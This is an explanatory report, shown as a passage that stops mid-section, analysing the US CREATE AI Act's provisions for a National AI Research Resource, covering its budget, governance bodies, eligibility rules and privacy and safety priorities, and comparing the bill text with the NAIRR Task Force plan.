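# What the CREATE AI Act Would Establish: The Governance and Design of the National AI Research Resource in the Bill Text

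## From the Task Force plan to the bills of July 2023

The CREATE AI Act is a United States bill to establish a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data, AI models, training, and test facilities for AI research. Its full title is the Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act. Members of both chambers of Congress introduced it in July 2023, committees in each chamber rewrote it in 2024, and sponsors introduced new versions in 2025 and 2026. The bill would make the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, responsible for the NAIRR. Much of the design comes from a plan that a federal Task Force published in January 2023.

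The legal definition of the NAIRR predates the bill and comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now part of the U.S. Code. It describes a system that gives researchers and students across scientific fields access to computing power, educational tools, user support, and publicly available, AI-ready datasets kept alongside the computing resources. Keeping them together matters because large datasets are slow and costly to move. The Task Force envisioned users signing in to a single web portal, requesting computing time, and running their work on machines belonging to many different providers.

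### The problem in the bill's findings

Bills often open with findings, which explain why Congress is acting and impose no duties. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) has five. The first four are that advanced AI research relies on computing and large datasets, that access to both is "often limited to very large technology companies", that the lack of access has left the research community without enough diversity, and that the country needs its full range of talent to keep its lead in AI. The fifth is that the Task Force recommended a NAIRR.

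Nearly the same findings appear in a draft bill at the back of the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). The second finding in that draft lists "well-resourced universities" alongside the large companies. The sponsors of the 2023 bill left the universities out, which sharpens the contrast between industry and everyone else but fits the Task Force's account less well, since its members described access concentrating in large firms, rich universities and national laboratories.

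The report cites published estimates that training a language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) costs about $50,000, and that training one with 1.5 billion costs about $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies fell. The report has less evidence for its finding about diversity. Hispanic people made up 18.9 percent of the population but earned 7 percent of the AI doctorates that went to U.S. residents in 2020. Black people made up 13.6 percent and earned 2 percent. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the price of computing rather than from other barriers to doctoral study.

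### The Task Force and its mandate

Congress had asked for a plan before anyone introduced this bill. The 2020 Act became law on January 1, 2021, as one division of that year's defense authorization act. Its section 5106 directed the head of NSF, in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), to set up a Task Force that would find out whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable and propose a roadmap for building and sustaining one.

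The U.S. Code fixes the membership at twelve technical experts. Four had to come from the Interagency Committee, the existing committee of federal agencies that coordinates AI research policy, four from universities and four from private organizations. The roadmap had to cover nine matters:

- goals, and metrics for success
- a responsible agency and a governance structure
- a model for setting strategy and allocating resources
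- the technical capabilities that a shared computing infrastructure needs
- barriers to the use of government datasets, with solutions
- security requirements and access controls
- privacy, civil rights and civil liberties requirements
- a plan for sustaining the resource, including federal funding and private partnerships
- agency roles and milestones

An interim report was due within twelve months of the last appointment and a final report six months after that. The Task Force would then dissolve within 90 days.

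NSF and OSTP launched the Task Force on June 10, 2021, with members from institutions including Stanford University, the Texas Advanced Computing Center and Google Cloud. It held eleven public meetings and received 84 responses to its first public request for information. It published its interim report in May 2022 and its final report on January 24, 2023, about two months behind the statute's schedule.

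The members concluded that a NAIRR was feasible and advisable. Under their plan, federal agencies would pay existing computing centers, cloud companies and data holders to serve NAIRR users through the common portal, rather than build a single national computing center. The mature system would have at least 18 such providers. NSF would be the administrative home, other agencies would help set the direction, and an outside organization would handle daily operations. Access would go mainly to U.S.-based researchers, educators and students, under privacy and civil-liberties safeguards.

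### What the plan would cost and how long it would take

The NAIRR Task Force estimated that the resource would cost about $2.6 billion over six years, in 2022 dollars. The components in its budget add up to slightly more, $2.65 billion.

| Component | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating Entity (the organization that runs the NAIRR) | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
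| External evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

Most of the money would pay for computing, data and training for users. Agencies would commit $750 million to a new group of providers every two years. Each provider would serve for up to six years, so about a third of the equipment would be replaced at a time. No single award could exceed $200 million.

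To reach these numbers, the Task Force started from one agency's spending on advanced computing between fiscal years 2016 and 2021. Demand exceeded supply in that period, and the Task Force calculated that meeting it would have cost over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or roughly $53 million per thousand users. It then allowed for growth in the field and added data, software and training. The method assumes that the average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of existing research machines. That is reasonable for many projects but far too low for training a large model, as the Task Force's own capacity figures show. The first stage of the NAIRR would give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each on a server with four graphics processors, or it would serve 25,000 people and up to 40 teams working at the scale of GPT-3. By these figures, one large-model team uses as much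 computing as 625 ordinary users, and the leading models of 2026 take far more computation to train than GPT-3 did.

The timetable has four phases. In the first, Congress authorizes and appropriates the money, and the agencies write the competition for the Operating Entity within six months and sign a contract by month twelve. In the second, the new operator hires staff, writes policies and connects the first providers. The third begins when the resource opens to users, at most nine months after the contract. That would be around month 21, which the report rounds to "approximately two years after program initiation". The fourth is steady operation. The report is inconsistent about when the resource would reach full capacity. Its computing estimate puts this near the end of year 2, but its buildout schedule gives agencies up to three years after the first opening just to fund all the necessary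 resources. The Task Force also described a pilot that could run in parallel and serve researchers sooner, and NSF launched one in January 2024.

### Two bills with one text

Six months after the report, on July 27, 2023, Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, introduced S. 2714 with Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds. Representative Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from California, introduced H.R. 5077 the next day. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, named Michael McCaul, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte as the other House sponsors. Each group of four had two Democrats and two Republicans. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

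The two are companion bills, so committees in both chambers can work on the same proposal at once. LegiScan's *US HB5077* (2023), a bill-tracking database entry, lists the Senate bill as "Same As" the House one. The governance and resources sections of a July 19 House draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), match the Senate bill except for small differences in wording, such as "not fewer than 3" employees where the Senate bill has "not less than 3". None of these differences changes a duty, so "2023 text" can refer to both bills.

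The House Science Committee's page for the House bill, *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023), lists OpenAI, IBM and Google among its endorsers. Google is one of the very large technology companies that the second finding refers to, and it also sells cloud computing, which the NAIRR would buy.

Legally, the 2023 text works by amending the 2020 Act in two places. One is section 5103, which sets up the Interagency Committee. A new subsection (e) there would create a Steering Subcommittee of federal agencies to oversee the NAIRR. The other change is a whole new Title LVI (the Roman numeral for 56) at the end of the Act, with four sections:

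- 5601, definitions
- 5602, establishment and governance
- 5603, the resources on offer
- 5604, processes and procedures, including the rules on users

The new title would be part of the older law, so that law's general definitions, such as the one for "artificial intelligence", would apply to it without being repeated. The 2023 text also takes its definition of "NAIRR" from section 5106, which created the Task Force. The findings are in section 2 of the bill itself and would stay outside the older law, whereas the Task Force's draft had placed them within Title LVI.

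### Permission to spend, and money to spend

Federal programs usually depend on two kinds of law. An authorizing law creates a program and sets an agency's duties. It may include an authorization of appropriations, a clause that permits Congress to spend up to a stated sum. The money has to come from an appropriations law, which Congress normally passes for one fiscal year at a time. Congress can provide less than the authorized sum, or nothing, and it can fund a program whose authorizing law states no sum.

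The Task Force urged Congress to "authorize and appropriate" funds, and its draft bill authorized $440 million for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2028. The six-year total of $2.64 billion almost exactly matches the plan's budget. The 2023 text has the same new title as that draft and much of the same structure, but it doesn't authorize a sum for any year.

The bill's only reference to funding of this kind is in section 5603(b), which requires the NAIRR to offer a minimum set of resources "subject to the availability of appropriations". That condition applies to the resources but does not appear in section 5602, which tells NSF to establish the NAIRR and open an office for it with at least three full-time employees. On a plain reading, NSF would have to create the institution even in a year when Congress gave it no extra money, though it could then offer users very little. By contrast, the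 2020 Act makes NSF's basic duty to set up a network of AI research institutes "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose", according to the U.S. Code.

A second gap concerns which agencies would pay. The Task Force wanted Congress to split the $2.25 billion appropriation for providers among several agencies, each of which would fund part of the system. Under the 2023 text, agencies on the Steering Subcommittee are "authorized to provide" resources or funding, which allows them to contribute but does not require it. The Task Force's draft had the same wording but also stated the sum. Because the 2023 text omits the sum, about 85 percent of the plan's budget would depend on later appropriations and each agency's choices. NSF could draw on its general research budget where the appropriations law allowed, but that would leave less for other research.

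The deadline looks stricter than the plan's timetable. Section 5602(a) gives the Director of NSF one year from enactment to establish the NAIRR. Under the plan, the agencies would have just signed a contract with the Operating Entity after one year, and users would wait about nine months more. Yet the Task Force's own draft bill also set a 12-month limit. The Task Force probably did not take "establish" to mean a working service. Its draft called for the first advisory boards within three months after establishment, and its timetable had the operator forming those boards early in its startup period. The 2023 text does not define "establish", sets no date for first service, and attaches no penalty to a missed deadline. NSF could therefore plausibly comply by setting up the office and choosing an operator within the year, even if the portal had not yet opened.

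### Versions of the bill

Bills lapse if they have not become law by the end of a two-year Congress, so the bills of July 2023 expired in January 2025 and later versions carry new numbers. In the list below, "orders a bill reported" means that a committee votes to send the bill to the full chamber, and a "substitute" is a committee amendment that replaces a bill's whole text.

- July 27, 2023: Heinrich introduces S. 2714 in the Senate.
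- July 28, 2023: Eshoo introduces H.R. 5077 in the House.
- July 31, 2024: the Senate Commerce Committee orders S. 2714 reported with a substitute, according to LegiScan's *US SB2714*.
- September 11, 2024: the House Science Committee orders H.R. 5077 reported, with amendments, by a voice vote that appears in Plural's *CREATE AI Act of 2023*.
- December 17, 2024: Senator Maria Cantwell formally reports S. 2714 with its substitute, printed in the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024).
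- 2025: House sponsors introduce a new version.
- April 29, 2026: Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Booker introduce S. 4441, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026).

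## Who would run the resource under the 2023 text

The 2023 text divides control of the NAIRR among federal officials, a nongovernmental operator and outside advisers. A group of federal agencies, chaired by a White House official, would set the resource's direction, NSF would supervise, and the operator would run it day to day under contract.

### The federal bodies

The Director of NSF must coordinate with the Steering Subcommittee when establishing the NAIRR (section 5602(a)). The Director also creates the Program Management Office and appoints its head (section 5602(b)).

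A new section 5103(e) would place the Steering Subcommittee inside the Interagency Committee. Under the U.S. Code, the Director of OSTP co-chairs the Interagency Committee with a representative of the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department, who changes every year. The Director alone would chair the Subcommittee, but could add assistant chairs on a rotating schedule. The Director would also pick the Subcommittee's members from the Interagency Committee. Each member would need substantial expertise, a record of funding or conducting AI research, or some other significant relationship with the NAIRR. The Director would review the membership at least once a year and could add or remove members. No agency, including NSF, has a guaranteed seat.

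Section 5103(e)(7) gives the Subcommittee these duties:

- approve the operating plan and request the budget, in coordination with NSF and the Program Management Office
- write the call for bids to become the Operating Entity, and help select the winner
- identify resources to bring into the NAIRR, take part in selecting and funding their providers, and direct the Operating Entity on how to allocate them
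- define key performance indicators (measures such as the number of users) and evaluate the NAIRR against them at least once a year
- publish an annual report with the results and any recommended changes
- oversee a periodic independent assessment

The annual report goes to the Director of OSTP, who also chairs the Subcommittee that writes it. The bill does not require the report to go to Congress, so the main outside check on it is its public release. The bill also sets no interval for the independent assessment and does not require anyone to publish it. The annual report has to summarize the Subcommittee's own evaluation, but not the independent assessment.

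The Program Management Office would oversee the NAIRR's daily functions from inside NSF. It would have at least three full-time employees and could include staff from other agencies that support the NAIRR. It would run the competition for the Operating Entity, enforce the contract, develop joint funding calls with other agencies, and find the independent evaluator. It would also have to assess the Operating Entity at least once a year and, if its performance is unsatisfactory, end the agreement and choose a replacement. The text does not define "unsatisfactory" or provide for a handover, although users would reach every machine and dataset through the departing operator's portal.

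### The operator and its advisers

The Operating Entity must be a nongovernmental organization. It can be an independent legal entity or a consortium, and the partners may include federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run with government money. A summary from Senator Heinrich's office, also titled *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, lists only universities and these centers as possible operators. The bill has no such limit, so a company could bid, alone or with a university. The bill also has no conflict-of-interest rule for an operator whose partners sell cloud computing to the NAIRR, though general procurement rules might cover that case.

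Section 5602(b)(3)(B) lists ten tasks the Office must delegate to the operator "with appropriate oversight". They include maintaining the portal, writing the NAIRR's policies and procedures, modernizing the infrastructure, training new users and publishing annual reports. The operator would also make NAIRR resources available to federal agencies and Congress to teach officials about AI, a task the Task Force had not proposed.

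Section 5602(c) requires Advisory Committees with members from government agencies, the private sector, academia and public interest groups. It doesn't fix their number, subjects or terms. It does exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on how the government takes advice from outside experts. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a report for Congress, explain what that law demands:

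- a charter that defines the committee's mission and duties, on file with the agency, Congress and others
- a fair balance of viewpoints among the members
- advance notice of meetings, which are normally open to the public
- records that the public can inspect
- an expected life of two years
- final decisions by federal officials, since the committees only advise

Even without the exemption, the law might not have applied. It covers committees that the President or an agency has "established or utilized", and courts can read those words narrowly. *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a chapter in a legal reference work, cites a 1999 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington about a panel that a consultant had convened for the Environmental Protection Agency. The contract required the panel and the agency had approval over its members, but the court held that the agency had neither established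 nor utilized it. The NAIRR's committees would also be created through a contractor, but an act of Congress would require their creation, and the law does cover committees that a statute mandates. With the exemption, the law would not apply to them. The Steering Subcommittee would also fall outside the law, because all its members would be federal officials. Nothing in the 2023 text would require any of the new bodies to meet in public.

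### An example: adding a cloud provider

Suppose that researchers need more graphics processors than the existing providers can supply, and a cloud company could fill the gap. The decision would pass through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The Subcommittee identifies new resources. The Operating Entity and Advisory Committees can suggest them. | 5103(e)(7)(C), 5602(b)(3)(B)(v), 5602(c) |
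| Invite bids | The Subcommittee and the Office develop the funding call. The Office's head, through the operator's Director, sets up the purchasing process. | 5103(e)(7)(A)(iv), 5602(b)(3)(A)(viii), 5603(a)(2) |
| Approve | The Subcommittee participates in the selection. No body has the final decision. | 5103(e)(7)(C) |
| Pay | NSF or another member agency provides the money, which can go through the Operating Entity. | 5103(e)(8) |
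| Connect | The Operating Entity adds the service to the portal. | 5602(b)(3)(B) |
| Review | The Office oversees use, and the Subcommittee evaluates the whole NAIRR every year. | 5602(b)(3)(A)(v), 5103(e)(7)(E) |

The 2023 text leaves a gap at the approval step. Under the NAIRR Task Force's earlier report, the Steering Committee or its designees would choose the winning providers after a review with the Office and the operator. Agencies would then sign contracts with those providers on common terms, or give the operator money to buy cloud services itself.

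The bill is also less clear than the Task Force's plan about how to remove a provider. The Task Force wanted outside evaluators to check each provider, with probation for poor performance and removal if it continued. Section 5603(a)(4) of the bill covers only resources that are "no longer available or needed". A cloud service that is slow but still in demand doesn't obviously fit, so the contract would have to cover that case.

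### The dispute over divided authority

The Program Management Office and the Subcommittee would choose the Operating Entity together. Section 5602 requires the Office to select it in coordination with the Subcommittee, and section 5103(e) requires the Subcommittee to work with the Office to set criteria, review candidates and select one. The definition in section 5601(5) suggests that the Office would have the last word if they disagreed, because it describes the Operating Entity as the one "selected by the Program Management Office". The Office is part of NSF, so it would presumably also handle the contract. But the Subcommittee approves the operating plan and requests the budget, so the Office could hardly impose an operator that the Subcommittee opposed.

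The Task Force's report set out a clearer hierarchy than the 2023 text. The Office would manage the review and recommend an award, the Steering Committee would approve the selection, and the Office would serve as the committee's "operational arm". The Task Force then dropped much of this hierarchy from its own draft bill, which had the two bodies coordinate, and the sponsors of the 2023 text kept that wording. At the meeting where members voted to send the plan to Congress, co-chair Tess DeBlanc-Knowles acknowledged that some elements "could be further fleshed out", according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023).

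The members had proposed a Board of Directors in their interim report, but they dropped it because the board and the Steering Committee might give the operator conflicting direction. A similar conflict is possible under the 2023 text. The Subcommittee would direct the Operating Entity on resource allocation, while the Office would oversee allocation and enforce the contract. The operator would receive conflicting instructions if, for example, one wanted more computing time for medical research and the other wanted it for AI safety.

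The bill further splits responsibility for measuring performance. The Operating Entity recommends the indicators, and the Subcommittee defines them with the Office and any relevant Advisory Committees. This improves on the Task Force's draft, in which the operator and the Steering Committee would each have set them. However, the Office must also establish "evaluation criteria for the NAIRR", and the text doesn't distinguish these from the indicators. The Subcommittee and the Operating Entity would each publish an annual report. The Operating Entity's report must cover the NAIRR's governance structures, so the contractor would publicly review the agencies that can replace it.

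The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects to this arrangement in *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023). It warns of "many veto points and overlapping responsibilities" that could slow purchases and strategic decisions. It also expects funding to vary with each agency's budget and the best-funded agencies to have too much influence over which research gets support.

The Subcommittee has explicit power to approve the operating plan, but most of the other provisions only require bodies to coordinate, consult or work together, so the complaint about veto points is somewhat overstated. Uncertainty about who decides is more likely to cause delay than vetoes are. The White House could settle a serious dispute, since the heads of OSTP and NSF both answer to the President, but that is a poor way to handle routine purchases.

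The argument for sharing control is that many agencies fund the researchers the NAIRR would serve. The Task Force accepted that a single agency would bring clear ownership and authority, but it expected that agency to favor its own mission. In fiscal year 2022, eleven departments, along with NSF and NASA, reported investments in AI research. NSF and the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services each spent more than $200 million. The American Action Forum also sees advantages in dividing the work, because OSTP has experience coordinating agencies and NSF has experience managing research grants.

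The Task Force based its model on shared X-ray, neutron and magnet laboratories, which the National Research Council had reviewed in 1999. At these laboratories, one "steward" agency is responsible for the core of the facility, and partners help pay for the experimental stations around it. The comparison is imperfect because the core of the NAIRR would account for only about 15 percent of the plan's budget.

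Whether shared control is worth the delay depends largely on who pays. If other agencies fund much of the computing, as the Task Force wanted, they have a strong claim to help decide how the NAIRR uses it. Heinrich's office instead expected NSF to be the primary funder, drawing on the $1 billion a year that the 2020 Act authorizes for it, while other agencies could contribute supercomputer time or data. NSF received $700 million for AI research in fiscal year 2023, and the plan would cost about $440 million a year. Under that arrangement, NSF would pay most of the cost, but a committee under OSTP would approve the operating plan.

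The NAIRR pilot links control to contributions more closely than the 2023 text does. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Management and Governance*, the pilot's steering committee consists of the agencies that contribute resources, and the committee appoints members to the program office. Under the 2023 text, an agency could have a seat without contributing anything, or contribute and later lose its seat.

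### What the operator would control

Eight provisions of the 2023 text give the Office's head a duty or power but require the head to exercise it "through the Director of the Operating Entity". They cover the Advisory Committees, the management of resources, privacy and ethics reviews, priorities for computing time, scientific integrity, cybersecurity, user fees and research security. The head, a federal official, would keep the legal responsibility, but the Director, a contractor's employee, would carry it out. The text has no rule on whether the head can overrule the Director or act alone.

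In practice, the operator would probably write most of the rules, and the Office would check them. The operator would also help appoint the committees that advise it, set the fees it collects, and audit resources it had helped bring in. The Office might have only three employees to supervise this work, though the Task Force recommended eight to ten.

Some duties would stay entirely with federal officials. For example, a federal statistical agency would complete any audits of the government's own statistical data, and the Director of NSF would enforce the exclusion of people who work for certain foreign governments.

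The sponsors also removed a safeguard from the Task Force's draft, which had the Office "overseeing the appointment of the Director and senior staff of the Operating Entity". Without that clause, the operator could hire the Director without federal approval, and the Office's head would act through that person. NSF could ask for a right of approval in the contract. Otherwise, its strongest remedy for a bad Director would be to replace the whole operating organization.

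### Differences from the Task Force plan

| Role | Task Force plan | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | NSF, on a majority recommendation | NSF |
| Steering body | Deputy or assistant secretaries; membership review every three years | Members whom the Director of OSTP selects; review at least every year |
| Chair | Director of the National AI Initiative Office | Director of OSTP |
| Operator | Nongovernmental organization or consortium | Nongovernmental organization or consortium |
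| Advisory boards | Science, technology and ethics boards, and a User Committee | Advisory Committees of any number and subject |
| Outside evaluator | Annual reports on the NAIRR and its operator | "Periodic" assessment |

The change of chair matters little because the National AI Initiative Office is part of OSTP, whose Director appoints the office's head, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9412* shows. The change in who decides membership matters more. In the Task Force's draft, both co-chairs of the Interagency Committee would decide which agencies belonged, which gave Commerce, NSF or Energy a say. The 2023 text gives that decision to the Director of OSTP alone. It also sets no minimum rank for members, whereas the Task Force wanted senior officials who could make commitments for their agencies.

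The sponsors cut the most from the provisions on advisory boards. The Task Force's draft exempted the boards from the advisory committee law but replaced some of that law's requirements with its own. Each board would meet at least twice a year, its members would serve no more than three years at a time, and the Office would publish its membership, meeting dates and recommendations annually. The sponsors kept the exemption but dropped these requirements. They also dropped the named Ethics Advisory Board, which under the plan would have handled complaints and examined how users applied AI.

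The Task Force's draft made the operator responsible for diversity and inclusion "in all aspects of the NAIRR". The 2023 text also leaves out that duty, though it still calls for outreach to underrepresented groups. The omission addresses part of the American Action Forum's criticism, its concern that diversity, equity and inclusion requirements might compete with the NAIRR's other goals or conflict with the Supreme Court's ruling on affirmative action in college admissions.

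Federal control over the operator is stronger in one respect than in the Task Force's draft. The draft required only a periodic assessment of the operator's performance, while the 2023 text requires an annual one and requires that an operator that performs badly be replaced. The outside evaluation is weaker than in the Task Force's plan because it has no set schedule or dedicated funding. One outside evaluation every five years could satisfy the text. By then, on the plan's two-year cycle, the agencies would have funded at least two groups of providers.

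## What the 2023 text would offer, to whom and under what conditions

Section 5603(b) of the U.S. Senate bill requires the NAIRR to offer computing, data, education and AI testbeds if Congress provides the money. Section 5604 sets the conditions of use, including eligibility and fees. Neither section sets an amount or a deadline.

### Computing and AI models

The computing resources must include machines at providers' own sites, cloud services, hybrids of the two, and "emergent resources". The text doesn't define the last term, which presumably means new kinds of hardware. The NAIRR Task Force wanted at least one experimental system early on, such as one with new chips for AI.

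The NAIRR must also specify an open-source software environment, a standard set of tools whose code anyone can inspect and modify. Under the plan, the same tools would run on every provider's machines, so a researcher could move a project from a university cluster to a commercial cloud without rebuilding it.

The sponsors added to the Task Force's draft bill an application programming interface (API) that provides "structured access" to AI models. A researcher's program can use an API to send inputs to a model on someone else's machine and receive the outputs. This costs far less than training a model and suits studies of how a model behaves, such as tests for bias. It is less useful for studying a model's inner workings, unless the interface also exposes them. The text does not specify which models the NAIRR would offer, or whether they would include the leading commercial ones.

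The sponsors also removed the draft's only hardware minimum, "not less than 1 large-scale machine-learning supercomputer". The plan called for a machine that could train models with one trillion parameters. It also set a goal of 48 to 60 million server hours when the NAIRR opened, and about three times as much at full capacity. Under the 2023 text, a small cluster and a modest cloud contract could meet the requirements. A fixed minimum would have become outdated quickly and been hard to justify in a bill that authorizes no money. But without one, the text does not guarantee that anyone could use the NAIRR to train a large model, the kind of work universities are least able to pay for themselves.

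### Data

Section 5603(b)(2) gives the NAIRR these tasks:

- publish standards that let data repositories work together, in coordination with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards
- select and develop repositories through competitive bidding
- set criteria for accepting datasets
- provide access to existing curated datasets
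- establish an open data commons, where users share and improve data, code and models
- explore ways to give users access to federal statistical data

The Task Force had considered paying a commercial "AI marketplace" to handle sharing among users. It thought a public commons was probably a better fit for a federally funded resource, but wanted the operator to be free to try both. The 2023 text requires the commons. It omits the public recognition and preferential access to NAIRR resources that the Task Force's plan suggested as incentives for people who contribute data or code.

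The duty on statistical data is the weakest in the list, because the NAIRR would only have to "explore options" with the Interagency Council on Statistical Policy, which coordinates the government's statistical agencies. The U.S. Code's *Application to access data assets for developing evidence* establishes one option, the standard process through which researchers and others request statistical agencies' data "for purposes of developing evidence". The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2022) explains in a memo that these agencies must keep people's responses confidential and use them only for statistics. Using machine learning to study unemployment would probably fit these terms, but training a general-purpose chatbot on the same records probably would not.

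Access to NAIRR computing would therefore not give researchers access to confidential statistics. The Task Force also wanted researchers to go through the existing approval process, but its draft bill, unlike the 2023 text, would have set up a working group to assess a secure site for large-scale analysis of government data.

### Education and testbeds

The NAIRR must curate teaching materials, train and support users, and run outreach for groups historically underrepresented in science and technology. The sponsors added the outreach requirement to the draft's list. The text does not require the operator to write its own AI courses. The Task Force considered that work outside the NAIRR's main mission.

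The NAIRR must help researchers gain access to AI testbeds and must compile "a comprehensive catalog of open AI testbeds", but it does not have to build any. The bill takes its definition of "AI testbed" from a provision that appears in FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 278h-1*. That provision says the Director of NIST "may establish testbeds" for robust and trustworthy AI, including ones that examine what makes systems fail or leaves them open to attack. Read strictly, the definition covers only testbeds that NIST has chosen to create, so the catalog could be short. The Task Force wanted a broader catalog that would add nonfederal testbeds to an existing federal inventory.

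The 2023 text may allow researchers to test more than the plan would. The Task Force did not intend its testbeds for validating commercial products. But one of the NAIRR's four purposes in section 5602(a) is to support the testing of AI systems "developed and deployed in the United States", which could include products already on the market.

### Who could use it

An eligible user must normally be a researcher, educator or student who is based in the United States and affiliated with an eligible organization that is also based there. Eligible organizations are:

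- colleges and universities
- nonprofit institutions
- federal executive agencies
- federally funded research and development centers
- small businesses that have received funding from an executive agency
- other categories that the Directors of NSF and OSTP add
- consortia of any of these

The table applies these rules to particular cases, on the assumption that the two Directors have not added any categories.

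| Person | Eligible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate student at a U.S. university | Yes | Students qualify, and there is no citizenship requirement. |
| Researcher at a startup with a federal small-business research grant | Yes | The grant meets the funding condition. |
| Researcher at a startup without federal funding | No | The firm is not an eligible organization. |
| Federal employee with a mission need | Yes | The employee does not have to be a researcher. |
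| Researcher with no affiliation | No | Every user needs an eligible organization. |
| Employee of a listed foreign government | No | The exclusion overrides any other affiliation. |
| Researcher at a large company | No | Only small businesses qualify. |
| Analyst at a state health department | No | State agencies are not on the list. |

The funding condition for startups is easy to meet. The text sets no minimum amount, time limit or required subject, so on a plain reading a small agricultural grant from ten years ago would count. The bill also sets aside a regulation that often prevents startups with venture capital from counting as small businesses, according to a footnote in the Task Force's draft. A well-financed startup with one old grant could therefore use the NAIRR, while a poorer one that had never won a grant could not. An earlier award is a poor measure of need, though it shows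 that a federal agency has dealt with the firm.

The 2023 text adds a rule that would let employees of federal agencies and federally funded research centers use the resource if they have a "demonstrable" mission need. A purchasing officer could use the resource to test an AI system before the agency buys it. The text doesn't specify who decides whether a need is demonstrable.

The plan was more generous to some other groups. It named state, local and Tribal agencies among the main users, although the Task Force left them out of its draft bill. It also offered researchers at larger companies limited access for work in the public interest. The draft bill let ineligible people buy computing time at cost, while the 2023 text lets only eligible users buy it.

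The Directors of NSF and OSTP could fill some of these gaps by making state agencies or startups without federal funding eligible. Independent researchers would be harder to include because the Directors' power is to add a "category of entity", which doesn't obviously describe a person working alone. These researchers might do better to affiliate with a nonprofit. The text does not require the affiliation to be a paid job.

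### Employees and agents of listed foreign governments

The bill excludes anyone who works for North Korea, China, Russia or Iran, or whom one of those countries has authorized to act on its behalf. It takes this list of countries from the U.S. Code's *Acquisition of sensitive materials from non-allied foreign nations* (2022), which restricts military purchases of certain magnets and metals.

The exclusion depends on employment or agency, not nationality. A Chinese citizen at a U.S. university could use the NAIRR unless they worked for the Chinese government or were authorized to act for it. A U.S. citizen who worked for the Iranian government could not. The text doesn't settle whether a state university's employee is "employed by a foreign country", which would matter for a professor on leave from a Chinese state university who holds a visiting post at a U.S. laboratory. The Director of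 NSF must enforce the exclusion, but the bill does not prescribe a method, such as a disclosure form or a background check.

The Task Force's draft had no such exclusion. The reference to the list became outdated before the 2023 bills expired. Congress moved the list to another subsection in December 2024, as a later edition of the U.S. Code shows, and the cited paragraph now covers who can approve exceptions for military purchases.

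### Applying for computing time

Eligible users would still have to apply. The draft bill required an application form and several selection processes, with closer scrutiny of larger or more sensitive requests, but the sponsors dropped that provision. The 2023 text refers to reviewing and ranking applications but leaves the procedure to the operator, under NSF's oversight.

The Task Force had worked out a procedure in some detail. Federal agencies would receive a share of the NAIRR's computing credits and could award them along with research grants. The operator would handle other requests according to their size:

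- For small requests, worth about $1,000 or enough for one class for a semester, staff would decide in less than two weeks.
- For larger research projects, panels of experts would meet every quarter.
- Users who needed more than their free allocation could buy it.

The operator's leadership would also control 5 to 10 percent of the resources, to be used for urgent needs such as research during a pandemic. The 2023 text would allow NSF and the operator to adopt all of this but would not require it.

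### Privacy, ethics and civil liberties

Section 5604(b) requires the Program Management Office, acting through the operator, to establish requirements for users, a review process for applications, and a process for auditing the NAIRR's resources and the research done with them. All three must address privacy, ethics, civil rights and civil liberties, safety, security and trustworthiness. Section 5603(a) adds a review of the resources for ethical, privacy and civil-liberties concerns.

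Suppose a university team wants to train a model on hospital records to predict which patients will develop an infection. The operator would check the dataset before offering it through the NAIRR and would review the team's application. Later, an audit could examine whether the model revealed information about individual patients or worked badly for some groups.

The head of a designated statistical agency and the Chief Statistician of the United States would together audit federal statistical data. Designated agencies include the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to the U.S. Code's *Presumption of accessibility for statistical agencies and units*. This would keep confidential records under the control of agencies that already have a legal duty to protect them.

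The bill provides few means of enforcement. If the audit of the hospital project found a serious privacy problem, the bill would not require the operator to suspend the team, delete the model or notify the patients. It also sets no schedule for audits, does not require publication of their results, and includes no procedure for complaints or appeals by people harmed by a project. Existing privacy laws would still apply, and the Office must work with NSF's privacy official and general counsel to ensure the NAIRR complies with them. The operator could write penalties into its user agreements. Replacing the operator would be a drastic response to a problem with one project.

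The Task Force proposed stronger ethics controls than the 2023 text contains. Under its plan, an Ethics Advisory Board would have helped write the review criteria, federal officials would have checked them, and the operator would have published them. The operator would also have quarantined datasets with legal or ethical problems and kept an archive of retired datasets so that researchers could study their biases. All users would have had to complete training on privacy and civil liberties before gaining access and again each year. The 2023 text requires training only for new users and does not make access depend on it.

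### Priority for safety and public-interest research

Section 5604(b)(3) of the bill favors projects on privacy, ethics, civil rights and civil liberties, safety, security, risk mitigation and trustworthiness. The operator must consider a project's connection to these topics when it decides on access to computing. It must also give "a significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects that focus mainly on them. When demand exceeds supply, it must consider such projects "on a priority basis" as it ranks applications.

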